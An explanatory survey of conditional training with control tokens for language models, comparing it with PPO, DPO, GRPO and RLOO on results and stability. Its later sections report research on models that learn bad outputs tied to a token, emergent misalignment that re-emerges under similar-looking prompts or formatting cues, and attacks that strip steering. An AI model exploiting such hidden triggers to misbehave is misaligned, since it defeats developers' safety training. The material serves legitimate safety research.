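Controllable Preference Optimization, by Guo and colleagues, uses one control token each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and each token requests a level from 1 to 5. The first stage is conditional training with these tokens. The second is DPO, where the preferred response is the one that comes closest to the requested levels and scores well on any quality for which the prompt sets no level.

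They trained Mistral-7B, a 2023 model, on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 grades, Anthropic's preference data and a new set of 3,000 harmful instructions. GPT-4 then graded the results from 1 to 10:

| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.53 | 8.20 | 2.58 | 5.77 |
| PPO | 6.65 | 8.14 | 2.96 | 5.92 |
| DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Conditional training only | 6.43 | 8.50 | 5.18 | 6.70 |
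| Both stages, helpfulness token | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| Both stages, honesty token | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| Both stages, harmlessness token | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |
| Both stages, matching token for each test | 7.11 | 8.66 | 7.30 | 7.69 |

Conditional training alone had a higher average than PPO or DPO here, one of its better results. However, its prompts included a preference token, presumably the one that matched each test, which was help the other methods did not have.

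The headline average of 7.69 needs the same caution because it combines the best result from each of three tokens, and no single token averaged more than 6.71. In practice, it isn't possible to tell from a user's request which quality a grader will check. With the harmlessness token, the model resisted attacks well but became much less helpful. Guo and colleagues do show an example that uses all three tokens at once. In it, the model declines to explain how to hide money from the police and suggests legal ways to manage it.

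If conditional training used matching tokens, the contrastive stage added 0.68 points for helpfulness, 0.16 for honesty and 2.12 for harmlessness. Some of the gain may come from extra training, since that stage used another 120,000 preference pairs.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Direct comparisons on current models are hard to find. The closest recent one is *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026), whose main experiments use Llama 2, from 2023. The comparison includes RiC, a method that puts reward scores in the prompt and trains with cross-entropy. Reward models supplied the training scores and also graded the outputs.

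The aim was to let users choose a balance between two qualities, such as humour and helpfulness. To compare the methods, He and colleagues measured each one's hypervolume, the area of the two-reward chart that its results cover. A larger area means better results over a wider range of balances.

| Method | Humour and helpfulness | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiC: scores in the prompt, cross-entropy | 6.69 | 9.26 | 7.97 |
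| A separate PPO model for each balance | 6.77 | 9.05 | 7.91 |
| Preferences in the prompt, PPO | 14.18 | 10.22 | 12.20 |

RiC tied with ordinary PPO while training one model instead of several. The comparison slightly favored RiC, because the researchers tested it at 11 balances and PPO at five, and extra points can only enlarge the area. RiC also followed the requested balance less reliably. The rank correlation between the requests and the rewards averaged 0.85 for RiC, against 1.00 for both PPO methods.

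The best method again combined a condition in the prompt with a loss that directly optimizes the reward. He and colleagues attribute the gap to RiC having no explicit step to improve the model beyond its data.

Newer work has mostly moved from control tokens to the related question of whether reinforcement learning does more than filtered fine-tuning. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers. It also describes an argument by Samineni and colleagues (2025) that, under common assumptions, GRPO amounts to repeated, filtered supervised training. Their supervised version learned from both correct and incorrect answers and performed about as well as GRPO.

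The feedback-conditional policy fits this pattern, since it matched GRPO only after its online stage of repeated sampling and relabelling.

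## Evidence on training stability

A method with slightly worse results can still be the better choice if its training runs rarely fail. Advocates of conditional training often claim that it is more stable than PPO, but "stable" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own test.

| Meaning of stability | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The loss does not diverge | Track the loss and the size of the gradients during the run |
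| Random seeds make little difference | Repeat the run with several seeds and compare the results |
| Settings make little difference | Vary the learning rate, the KL penalty and so on |
| Quality and diversity do not collapse | Grade samples throughout the run and measure how varied they are |

A method that reliably produces the same bad model would pass a test of variation between seeds but fail a test of model quality.

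### Why conditional training should be stable

The best argument for stability is that the cross-entropy loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is also bounded at the network's output, where the absolute gradients on the vocabulary's scores sum to at most 2 for each token. If a method instead gives bad answers a negative weight, its loss has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. PPO uses clipping and a KL penalty partly to control this kind of problem. The argument supports the first meaning of stability, although a high enough learning rate can make any network's loss diverge.

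Fixed targets and fixed data are mainly a reason to expect little variation between seeds. In offline training, the seed changes little besides the order of the records and the starting values of any new weights. In online training, a small early difference changes what the model writes, which changes what it trains on next.

Fixed data should also help prevent collapse. If a model that trains on its own samples stops producing some kind of answer, that kind disappears from its data and may never return. A fixed dataset keeps such answers in the loss. This protection has limits, however. *Quark* found that training only on its best group sharply reduced the variety of the text.

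Conditional training also has no value network. *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024), a survey, describes this as a great simplification in the Decision Transformer, which neither fits value functions nor computes policy gradients. Leaving out the value network removes a second learning rate and a common source of bad training signals, which helps keep the loss well behaved and sensitivity to settings low. But conditional training adds other settings, such as the threshold for a good label and the score to request when using the model.

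Ordinary fine-tuning and filtering have the same advantages as training with control tokens, and the offline variant of PPO has some of them. Repeated sampling also means that the training data is no longer fixed. The feedback-conditional policy uses a cross-entropy loss throughout, but that loss could still become unstable in the online stage.

### A comparison with PPO at 8 billion parameters

Hu and colleagues claim most directly that their offline methods ensure more stable training than PPO. They started with an 8-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on about 100,000 instruction examples. A reward model trained on two public sets of human comparisons scored their roughly 100,000 samples.

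Three methods trained on the scored samples. Filtering kept only samples with above-average scores, reward-weighted regression gave higher-scoring samples more weight in the loss, and conditional training added the score to the prompt. PPO trained on the prompts from the same samples, and the same reward model scored its new answers.

The test set had 160 prompts from the Vicuna benchmark and MT-Bench. GPT-4 received all five models' answers to a prompt together and rated each from 1 to 10.

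| Training | Vicuna | MT-Bench | Average | A100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction fine-tuning only | 6.62 | 6.29 | 6.45 | not reported |
| Filtering | 6.33 | 5.78 | 6.05 | 27.5 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 5.93 | 5.31 | 5.62 | 64 |
| Conditional training | 7.65 | 6.47 | 7.06 | 65 |
| PPO | 7.42 | 6.62 | 7.02 | 730 |

A lead of 0.04 points is far too small to show whether conditional training or PPO is better, and each method scored higher on one benchmark. Human reviewers also ranked the two about equal, ahead of the other three methods. The reviewers judged content, clarity and tone, but did not check whether the answers were true. Hu and colleagues converted the rankings into average scores and published no win rates.

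The abstract of the paper's first version described conditional training as better than PPO, while the introduction also described the two as comparable. The revised abstract uses only "comparable", which fits the scores better.

The reported compute also changed, from 12.3% of PPO's in the first version (90 GPU-hours against 730) to about 9% in the revised version (65 GPU-hours, including the time spent preparing and scoring the data). Both figures are far below PPO's, but part of the difference is due to the PPO software. PPO ran on 12 machines with eight GPUs each, and some had to wait for others to finish. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they had done little to optimise this system.

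The researchers who trained models with good and bad control tokens did not measure stability. They published no training curves and no repeated runs with different seeds, and they inferred the stability advantage from the loss function, which resembles that of supervised fine-tuning. Their closest evidence is a remark that they matched PPO without careful tuning. That bears on sensitivity to hyperparameters, but they used a single learning rate for all the offline methods and did not report results at others.

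The results also show that a well-behaved loss does not guarantee a better model. The same argument for stability applies to filtering and reward-weighted regression, but GPT-4 rated the models trained with each method below the model they started from.

Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, make a similar claim on a smaller scale. They trained GPT-2 models with 82 and 355 million parameters to suggest replies for customer service agents. A reply earned a reward of 1 if it was close enough in meaning to what the human agent had written, and 0 otherwise. Because there are only two possible rewards, their version of the Decision Transformer is conditional training with a good and a bad token. This method and fine-tuning on the best replies both raised the average reward by 1.5% to 5%, depending on the dataset, without worsening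 perplexity. The perplexity result is evidence against a collapse in fluency, but it doesn't measure how much the results depend on the random seed.

### Variation between seeds

Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, measured variation between seeds by training LLaMA-7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues with 12 methods and three seeds each. Their method, A-LoL, discards answers that score below the reference model's expected score on the same prompt. It weights the rest by how far they exceed that expected score and by the ratio of their probabilities under the current and reference models.

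The table gives the average reward on test prompts and the average length of the answers, with the spread over seeds.

| Method | Reward | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 51.9 ± 0.5 | 43.3 ± 3.5 |
| The same, weighted by reward | 54.8 ± 0.4 | 42.7 ± 1.1 |
| DPO | 58.6 ± 0.8 | 66.7 ± 5.9 |
| DPO without a reference model | 52.3 ± 1.4 | 90.5 ± 1.1 |
| A-LoL | 57.3 ± 0.3 | 42.3 ± 1.9 |
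| PPO | 48.0 ± 0.2 | 16.9 ± 0.6 |

Conditional training was not among the 12 methods compared. Baheti and colleagues left out methods that require extra manipulation of the data, and they list *Quark* as one of these. The most similar method in the table is fine-tuning on preferred answers, which uses the same loss but no control tokens or bad answers. Its reward varied less than DPO's, so the reward from conditional training may well vary less too, but this experiment did not test that.

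The spreads also come from only three seeds, so the gap between 0.3 for A-LoL and 0.8 for DPO could easily be chance. If the spreads are standard deviations and the results are roughly normal, an observed spread of 0.5 is compatible with a true spread anywhere between about 0.3 and 3. DPO's validation reward also varied more during training than ordinary fine-tuning's, which is more convincing evidence of instability.

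PPO varied least across seeds and had the lowest reward. Its answers averaged 17 tokens, compared with 47 for the preferred answers in the test set. It scored well on harmlessness and badly on helpfulness, so the model had apparently learned to give the same short, safe replies with every seed. PPO was the most stable method in the study by the second meaning of stability and the least stable by the fourth.

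The study also shows that offline training can diverge. Without a clip on the probability ratio, A-LoL's loss soon became undefined and the model degenerated. The ratio for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios, so raising each of 100 token probabilities by 1% multiplies it by 2.7. Even with a clip that allowed ratios from 0.1 to 1.9, 89% of answers fell outside the range. Conditional training has the advantage of not using this ratio.

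### How stable PPO is with good settings

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (*Unpacking DPO and PPO*, 2024) used DPO and PPO to train a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2 on five preference datasets. PPO had a higher average score across 11 benchmarks on every dataset, with a mean advantage of 0.7 points. They describe their PPO training as stable and list the choices behind it. They started the value network from the reward model, gave a large negative reward to answers cut off at the length limit, kept the KL penalty fixed, and used each batch of answers for only one round of updates.

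Several rounds of updates on the same batch destabilised training, and more than one pass over the prompts sometimes made it collapse entirely. To save time, the researchers also tried sampling 512 answers at once and training on them in eight smaller batches. Their code, like most PPO programs, computed the value network's predictions once for the whole set, so the later batches used outdated predictions. This severely destabilised training, because the value network did not learn fast enough to give reliable advantages. Recomputing the predictions for each small batch fixed this instability. The run took 12 hours instead of 60, but the score was 0.6 points lower.

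Weakening the KL penalty sharply reduced performance with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, whereas a 70-billion-parameter one tolerated weaker penalties. PPO can therefore train reliably, but these measurements support its reputation for being sensitive to settings.

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) attributes the difficulty to PPO's components rather than to reinforcement learning itself. PPO's safeguards were designed for networks that start from random weights, where a bad update can be disastrous. A language model that has already been fine-tuned concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, and its updates are small. In their experiments, PPO's clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time, and removing it did no harm. Performance also fell steadily as PPO relied more on the value network's predictions and less on the rewards it received.

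They therefore went back to REINFORCE and to a variant called RLOO, which samples $k$ answers to each prompt and compares each with the average of the others. The gradient is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\Big]\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of answer $y_i$ after the KL penalty. It needs no value network. GPT-4 compared the trained models' outputs with the original ones in each dataset.

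| Method | Reddit summaries, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| Fine-tuning on the best of four samples | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

PPO again produced very short answers in dialogue, averaging 16.5 tokens with Llama. Two teams got almost the same failure with the same base model and dataset. Answers from RLOO, which is also an online method, averaged about 60 tokens, so online reinforcement learning in general is very unlikely to be the cause.

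Fine-tuning on the best sample is the most relevant comparison for conditional training, because both use cross-entropy. Ahmadian and colleagues found it more sensitive than RLOO to the strength of the KL penalty and to random noise in the rewards. With a strong penalty, it earned less reward than RLOO and still drifted further from the reference model. They attribute this to training on only the top-ranked answer, which makes the method highly vulnerable to ranking errors.

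Conditional training keeps the other answers, but it may share some of this sensitivity to noise. RLOO gives two answers with nearly equal rewards weights close to zero, so it has little effect if noise swaps them. Training with good and bad tokens gives such a pair the same weight as a pair whose rewards differ widely.

### Collapse in current reinforcement learning

By 2026, most of this research was on GRPO and its variants, and researchers worried most about collapse. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calls collapse the most common way for a training run to fail. Typically, the entropy of the model's predictions (how spread out its choices are) falls from 0.4 to below 0.05 within 20 to 50 steps, and the model writes the same answer every time.

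The guide attributes one kind of collapse to the symmetric clip that GRPO inherited from PPO. With the usual limit of 20%, training stops pushing up a token with a probability of 1% once it reaches 1.2%, while a token at 80% can rise to 96%. This makes it hard for rare tokens to become common. The recommended fixes include raising the upper limit to 28%, adding a small entropy bonus and lowering the learning rate. Another kind of collapse comes from groups whose answers all pass or all fail, which give GRPO no training signal.

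Researchers disagree about the cause. *STARE* (2026) traces the problem to the gradients of individual tokens and adds that sampling at a higher temperature only delays it. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) argues that the distribution the model is trained towards degrades over a long run as random errors accumulate. If that is right, offline conditional training has an advantage, because its target is fixed.

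A model that has found the right answer should become more certain, so falling entropy is not always a fault. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents over 75 or more rounds of tool use, treats a continued fall in entropy as collapse only when the reward has stopped rising. The program then resumes training from the last good checkpoint with a lower learning rate and a larger entropy bonus.

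Some collapses come from the software rather than the algorithm. Developers usually generate answers with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. The two programs round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates this effect by using a generation program that matches the training program exactly.

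A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with REINFORCE began to get worse after step 280 when it used the ordinary program, and its reward on validation problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The reward reached 0.534 with the matched program. In a GRPO experiment on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the matched run held a training reward of about 0.93. The reward in one standard setup, in which the training program recomputes the old probabilities, fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps and later to almost zero. The usual KL measurements stayed flat during that first decline.

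A combination of existing corrections brought the ordinary program close to the matched one. *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy* (2026) reports that using the same 16-bit number format in both programs can also help, but that differences in low-level code and in how work is split between processors contribute just as much to the mismatch.

Conditional training should largely avoid this problem because its loss uses an answer's text and label, not the probability that the generating program assigned to the answer. Even with repeated sampling, a small mismatch would only slightly change which answers enter the data.

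Claims of stability need checking in newer work too. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, replace GRPO's advantages with ranks: the best answer in a group gets +2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them. On Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, this reached GRPO's final validation reward in fewer steps. They describe the learning as more stable, but their own theorem implies noisier updates. The squared size of the random part of the gradient is larger than GRPO's by a factor of

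$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)},$$

which is 1.7 for the groups of $G = 8$ answers in their experiments. What they measured was faster improvement.

### Which claims rest on measurement

Experiments have shown that PPO is sensitive to its settings, that GRPO-style runs can collapse, and that careful settings or simpler algorithms prevent many of these failures. The evidence that conditional training is more stable than PPO is much weaker. The mathematics gives good reason to infer that its loss will not diverge. The claim that its results vary less between seeds is still a guess, because Hu and colleagues reported no repeated runs and Baheti and colleagues did not test the method.

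The most doubtful claim is that training is not very sensitive to settings. The learning rate mattered more than any other setting in Ethayarajh and colleagues' experiments, and the feedback-conditional policy depended heavily on the number of training steps per batch. The best evidence against collapse is that *Quark*'s full method kept its text fluent and varied through many rounds.

A fair test would train conditional models, PPO and RLOO on the same data, with at least five seeds and several learning rates for each, and report how many runs failed. Until someone runs this test, lower cost and simpler software are better-supported reasons to choose conditional training than stability.

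## When the token is ignored, misread or misused

Even after a stable training run, the model may ignore its control tokens or associate them with something other than quality. If the tokens do work, the model has also learned to write bad outputs on request.

### When good and bad outputs look alike

Next-token training teaches a model to use a control token only if the token helps it predict the text. Suppose a dataset contains right answers to multiplication problems and wrong answers that each differ from a right one by a single digit. The token can help only with that digit, and only if the model can already work out the product. A model that can't multiply will write much the same digits after the good token as after the bad one.

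Earlier text can also make the token redundant. If an answer opens with an insult, the rest will probably be rude whichever token came first. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) capture both effects with the mutual information $I(Y; F \mid C)$. It measures how much a label $F$ adds to what the earlier text $C$ already reveals about a passage $Y$, and it is the most that the label can lower the loss on that passage. They splice their training documents to make the earlier text less informative, so that the model has to rely more on the labels.

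Developers can test whether a model ignores the control token by computing the probability of the same responses after the good token and after the bad token. If the two probabilities barely differ, the model is ignoring the token.

### Labels that stand for something else

Suppose half of a model's answers are long, and labellers pick the longer answer 70% of the time when the lengths differ. A long answer then has a 60% chance of receiving the good token, so 60% of the model's answers will be long when it is given the good token. Two more rounds of sampling and ranking would raise the share to 78%. The same happens with any trait that winning answers tend to share, such as the style of the model that wrote most of them.

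A developer who knows about the trait can give it its own token. If training includes a length token as well as a quality token, the prompt can ask for an answer that is both short and good. These labellers put all short answers at the same disadvantage, so among short answers the good token favours those that are better in other ways.

An experiment by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, supports naming the trait. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 2 or less. The test data reversed this correlation, so a model that relied on it did badly. Training with an instruction to rate ambiance reviews higher, then testing without it, recovered most of the lost accuracy. Instructions that named the wrong trait, such as food, worked much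 less well, so the remedy depends on the developer knowing which trait is misleading.

### Scores outside the data

Numerical labels let a developer request a score that the training data doesn't contain. Hu and colleagues requested an extreme score of 5.0. If their standardised scores followed a normal distribution, about one sample in 3.5 million would score that high, and they had about 100,000 samples. Roughly 2,300 of those samples would score 2.0 or higher, so a request for 2.0 would have had more data behind it.

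If a score never occurs, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero, and the cross-entropy loss puts no constraint on what the model writes after it. Rare scores are a milder form of the same problem. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give a bound that shows how rarity magnifies training errors. For a single response with a reward between 0 and 1, the trained model's average reward falls short of the ideal conditioned model's by at most

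$$\frac{\sqrt{2L}}{\alpha},$$

where $L$ is the average excess loss and $\alpha$ is the share of the data with the requested score. With an excess loss of 0.0002 nats, the shortfall is at most 0.2 if 10% of the data has that score. If only 1% does, the bound is 2, which guarantees nothing.

Asking for a more common score can fail as a remedy in tasks with many steps. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, the agent's first choice leads to one of two paths. The better path offers 1 point per step, but the agent that produced the data took the rewarding action on it 10% of the time. The worse path offers half a point per step, and the agent took the rewarding action half the time. Any whole-number total that both paths can reach is more common on the worse path, so requesting it favours the wrong first choice. Only the better path can produce totals above half the number of steps,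 and in a 20-step task these occur at most once in ten billion runs.

### Lucky outcomes

When chance affects the result, some good outcomes come from bad decisions. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates this with a choice between three options. The first always pays 1. The second is a gamble that pays 1 half the time and loses 6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. The third is a worse gamble that never pays exactly 1. The data comes from an agent that chose each option equally often.

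Now ask a perfectly trained model for a reward of 1. All the safe runs earned it, and so did half the runs with the first gamble, so two thirds of the matching runs chose the safe option and one third gambled. The model copies these proportions and earns

$$\tfrac{2}{3}(1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

on average, although it could have earned 1 every time. Conditioning does raise the chance of getting exactly 1, from 50% to 83%, but the model has learned only from the gambles that paid off. More data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. The Decision Transformer has this weakness.

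The fault can be much worse. Suppose a safe option pays 0.99 and a gamble pays 1 with a probability of 1% and nothing otherwise. Only the gamble ever pays exactly 1, so a model asked for 1 always gambles and earns 0.01 on average. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use this example to show that the loss can be large even when the environment is almost free of chance. They bound the gap between the requested total and the average total by

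$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the chance that a step turns out differently from usual and $H$ is the number of steps. Here $\alpha$ is again the share of runs with the requested total. Rare targets are therefore especially risky, because a large share of the runs that reach them may have been lucky.

Paster and colleagues prove that conditioning reliably achieves a goal only if knowing that a run reached the goal gives no extra information about the chance events in it. Their method, ESPER, groups runs by what the agent did and replaces each run's reward with its group's average. In the gambling task, winning and losing gambles then both get the label −2.5. ESPER earned the full reward of 1 in this task, while the best result from ordinary conditioning was −0.02. In a simplified version of the tile puzzle 2048, ESPER won 81% of games, compared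 with 57% for ordinary conditioning. However, ESPER has to learn to predict the environment, and its adversarial training can be sensitive to settings.

This problem mostly doesn't arise when the model writes a single response to a prompt. The prompt may be random, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound allows for a random starting point. After the prompt, the text depends only on the tokens the model generates, so $\varepsilon$ is zero. The only remaining luck is in how the response is judged. Under the pair rule, a noisy judge weakens the good token's effect, but the token still favours responses that are more likely to win.

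The same problem arises when a language model uses tools or holds a long conversation, because the model doesn't control what a website returns or what a user says next. If an agent deletes files without backing them up and happens not to need them, a judge who sees only the final result may label the whole run good.

### Advantage labels for robots

Chance has a large effect on how a robot's attempt at a task turns out, and recent robotics work shows how a developer can label individual actions instead of whole attempts. In $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, Amin and colleagues base each label on an estimated advantage, which indicates whether the action brought the robot closer to finishing than a scorer had predicted. The scorer's prediction at a later moment stands in for the rest of the attempt, so luck after that moment doesn't affect the label.

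The scorer has a language and vision network with 670 million parameters. The robot model combines a 4-billion-parameter network of the same kind with an 860-million-parameter network that generates movements. For each task, Amin and colleagues set the threshold for a positive label at the 30th percentile of the scorer's predictions. They also labelled as positive all corrections made by a human operator who took over during an attempt, which assumes that the operator always acts well.

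Training on the robots' own attempts more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with a model trained on demonstrations for the same task. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position that often led to failure. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. Advantage-weighted regression on the same data produced a slower robot with far fewer successes per hour, so extra data alone does not explain the gain.

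Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN*, study two ways such labels can fail: the scorer may assign the wrong label, or the robot model may ignore a correct one. They trained robots to stack bowls and hang a key, using 100 clean demonstrations and 100 with deliberate mistakes and recoveries for each task.

$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$-style labelling subtracts one prediction from another and applies a threshold, so a small error near the threshold can flip the label. ALIGN instead trains a classifier to output the label directly. The classifier is given two moments from the same clean demonstration and learns to output "positive" if the second comes more than 30 frames after the first. On new bowl-stacking data, it recognised 79.2% of the useful frames, compared with 71.1% for the thresholded scorer. For both methods, about 98% of the frames labelled positive were useful.

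ALIGN's other change is to feed the label into every layer of the part of the network that generates movements, where the label rescales and shifts the internal signals. A label given as text has to pass through the language part of the network before it can influence movement.

| Labels | How the label enters | Bowl stacking | Key hanging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, same data | Not used | 50.0% | 3.3% |
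| Thresholded scorer | Text | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| Classifier | Text | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Classifier | Every layer of the movement network | 90.0% | 56.7% |

Each figure comes from only 30 attempts, so the individual steps are uncertain. For bowl stacking, the 95% interval is 52% to 83% with text and 74% to 97% with the stronger connection. A more direct measurement supports the explanation. Wang and colleagues changed the label while holding the camera images and everything else fixed, and checked whether the predicted movement changed in a consistent way. The change was least consistent with a text label and most consistent with ALIGN. An ordinary language model has no separate movement network, so it may not share this weakness, but the same kind of test would work on it.

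Filtering was again competitive. On a door-opening task, ALIGN succeeded in 86% of 50 attempts, and fine-tuning only on the frames its classifier had labelled positive succeeded in 76%. The gap could be due to chance. The classifier had labelled only 5.7% of the frames negative.

### Bad outputs on request

Conditional training teaches a model to write bad outputs and to associate them with a token. This is reasonable to accept because the contrast between the good and bad tokens provides the model's built-in score and strengthens guidance, and because the model learns things from the bad examples that it would miss if they were filtered out. A special token is also easy to control, since the developer can stop the tokenizer from producing it from users' text, block the model from writing it, and delete it from the vocabulary after training.

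Deleting the token leaves the behaviour in the model's weights, and other text may still bring it out. If the bad training examples share a topic or format, a prompt with that topic or format could have a similar effect to the token. Plain-word labels such as "Bad" are harder to protect because users can type them. Anyone with an open model's weights can restore a deleted token or fine-tune the model to behave badly without it. Conditional training made Korbak and colleagues' models harder to attack, but they were still vulnerable.

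Castillo and colleagues explain that a model without a label has to infer from the context what kind of text it is continuing, so whoever writes the context can influence that guess. A label removes the need to guess, but an ordinary language model receives the label and the context through the same channel, and a long or hostile context can override the label.

### A control channel that text cannot change

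*Steerable by Design* extends Korbak and colleagues' good and bad tokens by giving the labels a separate network. An encoder reads the labels, and the language model can use the encoder's output at every step, but nothing in the text can change that output. The main model, Mancelle-3B, has 844 labels instead of two. Castillo and colleagues derived them from features that an interpretability tool found in another model's activations. Each label can mark its feature as present or absent in the next passage. When no operator sets the labels, the model predicts them from its own text.

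To test the channel, the researchers steered models towards a concept and let an attacker add text to the prompt to remove the concept. A judge scored how strongly the concept appeared in the answers. In the first test, the attacker was a language model that could revise its text up to eight times.

| Model and method of steering | Concept score kept after the attack |
|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, labels fitted to examples | 92% |
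| Mancelle-3B, labels derived from a description | 88% |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned to follow steering instructions | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ordinary prompt | 26% |
| SmolLM3-3B, ordinary prompt | 19% |

Ordinary prompts are a weak baseline here, and fine-tuning Pythia on steered conversations closed most of the gap. The two approaches differed more under stronger attacks. When an attacker could optimise the model's numerical inputs, Mancelle-3B kept 81% of its concept score, while the versions of Pythia fine-tuned for steering kept 33% to 42%. The best-controlled comparison was between a 412-million-parameter Mancelle model and an ordinary language model of nearly the same size trained on the same data. After the attacks, Mancelle's concept scores were between 1.25 and 1.50 out of 2, while the ordinary model's best was 0.83.

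The separation isn't complete, since an attack that also changed vectors inside Mancelle-3B's layers removed most of the steering. The researchers also warn that hostile text could distort the labels when the model predicts them itself, although they expect such an attack to need access to the model's internals. Labelling a dataset without repetition would take about half as much computing as the pretraining run. The experiments tested whether a chosen concept survived an attack, which is only indirect evidence about keeping a model from producing bad outputs.

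### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting also ties unwanted behaviour to a label, but the label is an ordinary instruction and the model is used without any label. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Inoculation Prompting* (a separate paper from Wichers and colleagues' of the same title) with mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers teaches GPT-4.1 to write in both Spanish and capitals. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it for the test, the model answered in English, often in capitals.

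Their explanation is that the model already gives Spanish a high probability after the instruction, so the loss creates little pressure to make Spanish more likely everywhere. The effect therefore depends on what the instruction means. In a harder test, they trained on insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment, where a model behaves harmfully in unrelated conversations. An instruction that mentioned flawed code prevented most of this, but a similar one that mentioned code but not the flaw did not.

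Wichers and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2 model on programs that passed the one visible test but failed on other inputs. The training instructions asked for such programs. With two of the four versions of the instructions, the model wrote more correct programs than before training, although none of the programs it trained on were correct. In four settings, instructions that drew out more bad behaviour before training also tended to protect better against it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. Small changes in wording could spoil the effect. On a task about flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

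In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tested the closest equivalent of a bad token. A new token has no meaning at first, so it can't make bad behaviour unsurprising. They therefore first trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of invented documents describing AI systems that behave unsafely only in a context marked by the new token. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token.

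The model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same system prompt but not trained on the documents. On broader tests of misaligned behaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%. Ordinary inoculation prompting reduced risky advice further and did about as well on the broader tests. The benefit of the new token did not carry over reliably to models with 30 and 550 billion parameters.

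### How far the separation holds

Standard tests can overstate how complete the separation is. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) confirms that inoculation prompting removes emergent misalignment on the usual questions, but also finds that the misalignment returns when the inoculation prompt is present. Harmless prompts with a similar form also bring it back, even some with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own outputs or including written reasoning reduced this leakage but did not eliminate it. O'Brien and colleagues found the same kind of leakage with their new token. Prompts similar to those used in fine-tuning increased misalignment even when the token was absent.

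Dubiński and colleagues also ran an experiment that is closer to conditional training, because it mixed good and bad data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but 25% were when a system prompt asked it to format its answers as Python strings. The data had no control tokens, so the model had used the look of the code as its cue. A model trained with a bad token might also learn such cues, and they could still trigger misaligned answers when the token is blocked.

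*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts that bring back more of the suppressed behaviour produce internal activations closer to those from the inoculation prompt. Developers looking for these cues could therefore use activations to choose which prompts to test.

Researchers have also tried to narrow or remove the trigger. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the inoculation prompt to only part of the data. In its experiments on harmful advice, with 5% of the data inoculated, prompts structured like the inoculation prompt still leaked the most. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a more direct remedy, putting the inoculation prompt back and training the model to answer as it would without the prompt.

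The equivalent for conditional training would be to teach the model to write good answers after the bad token as well. This would remove the contrast between the two tokens that scoring and guidance depend on, so it would suit only a developer who needs neither. Other cues might still trigger the bad behaviour.
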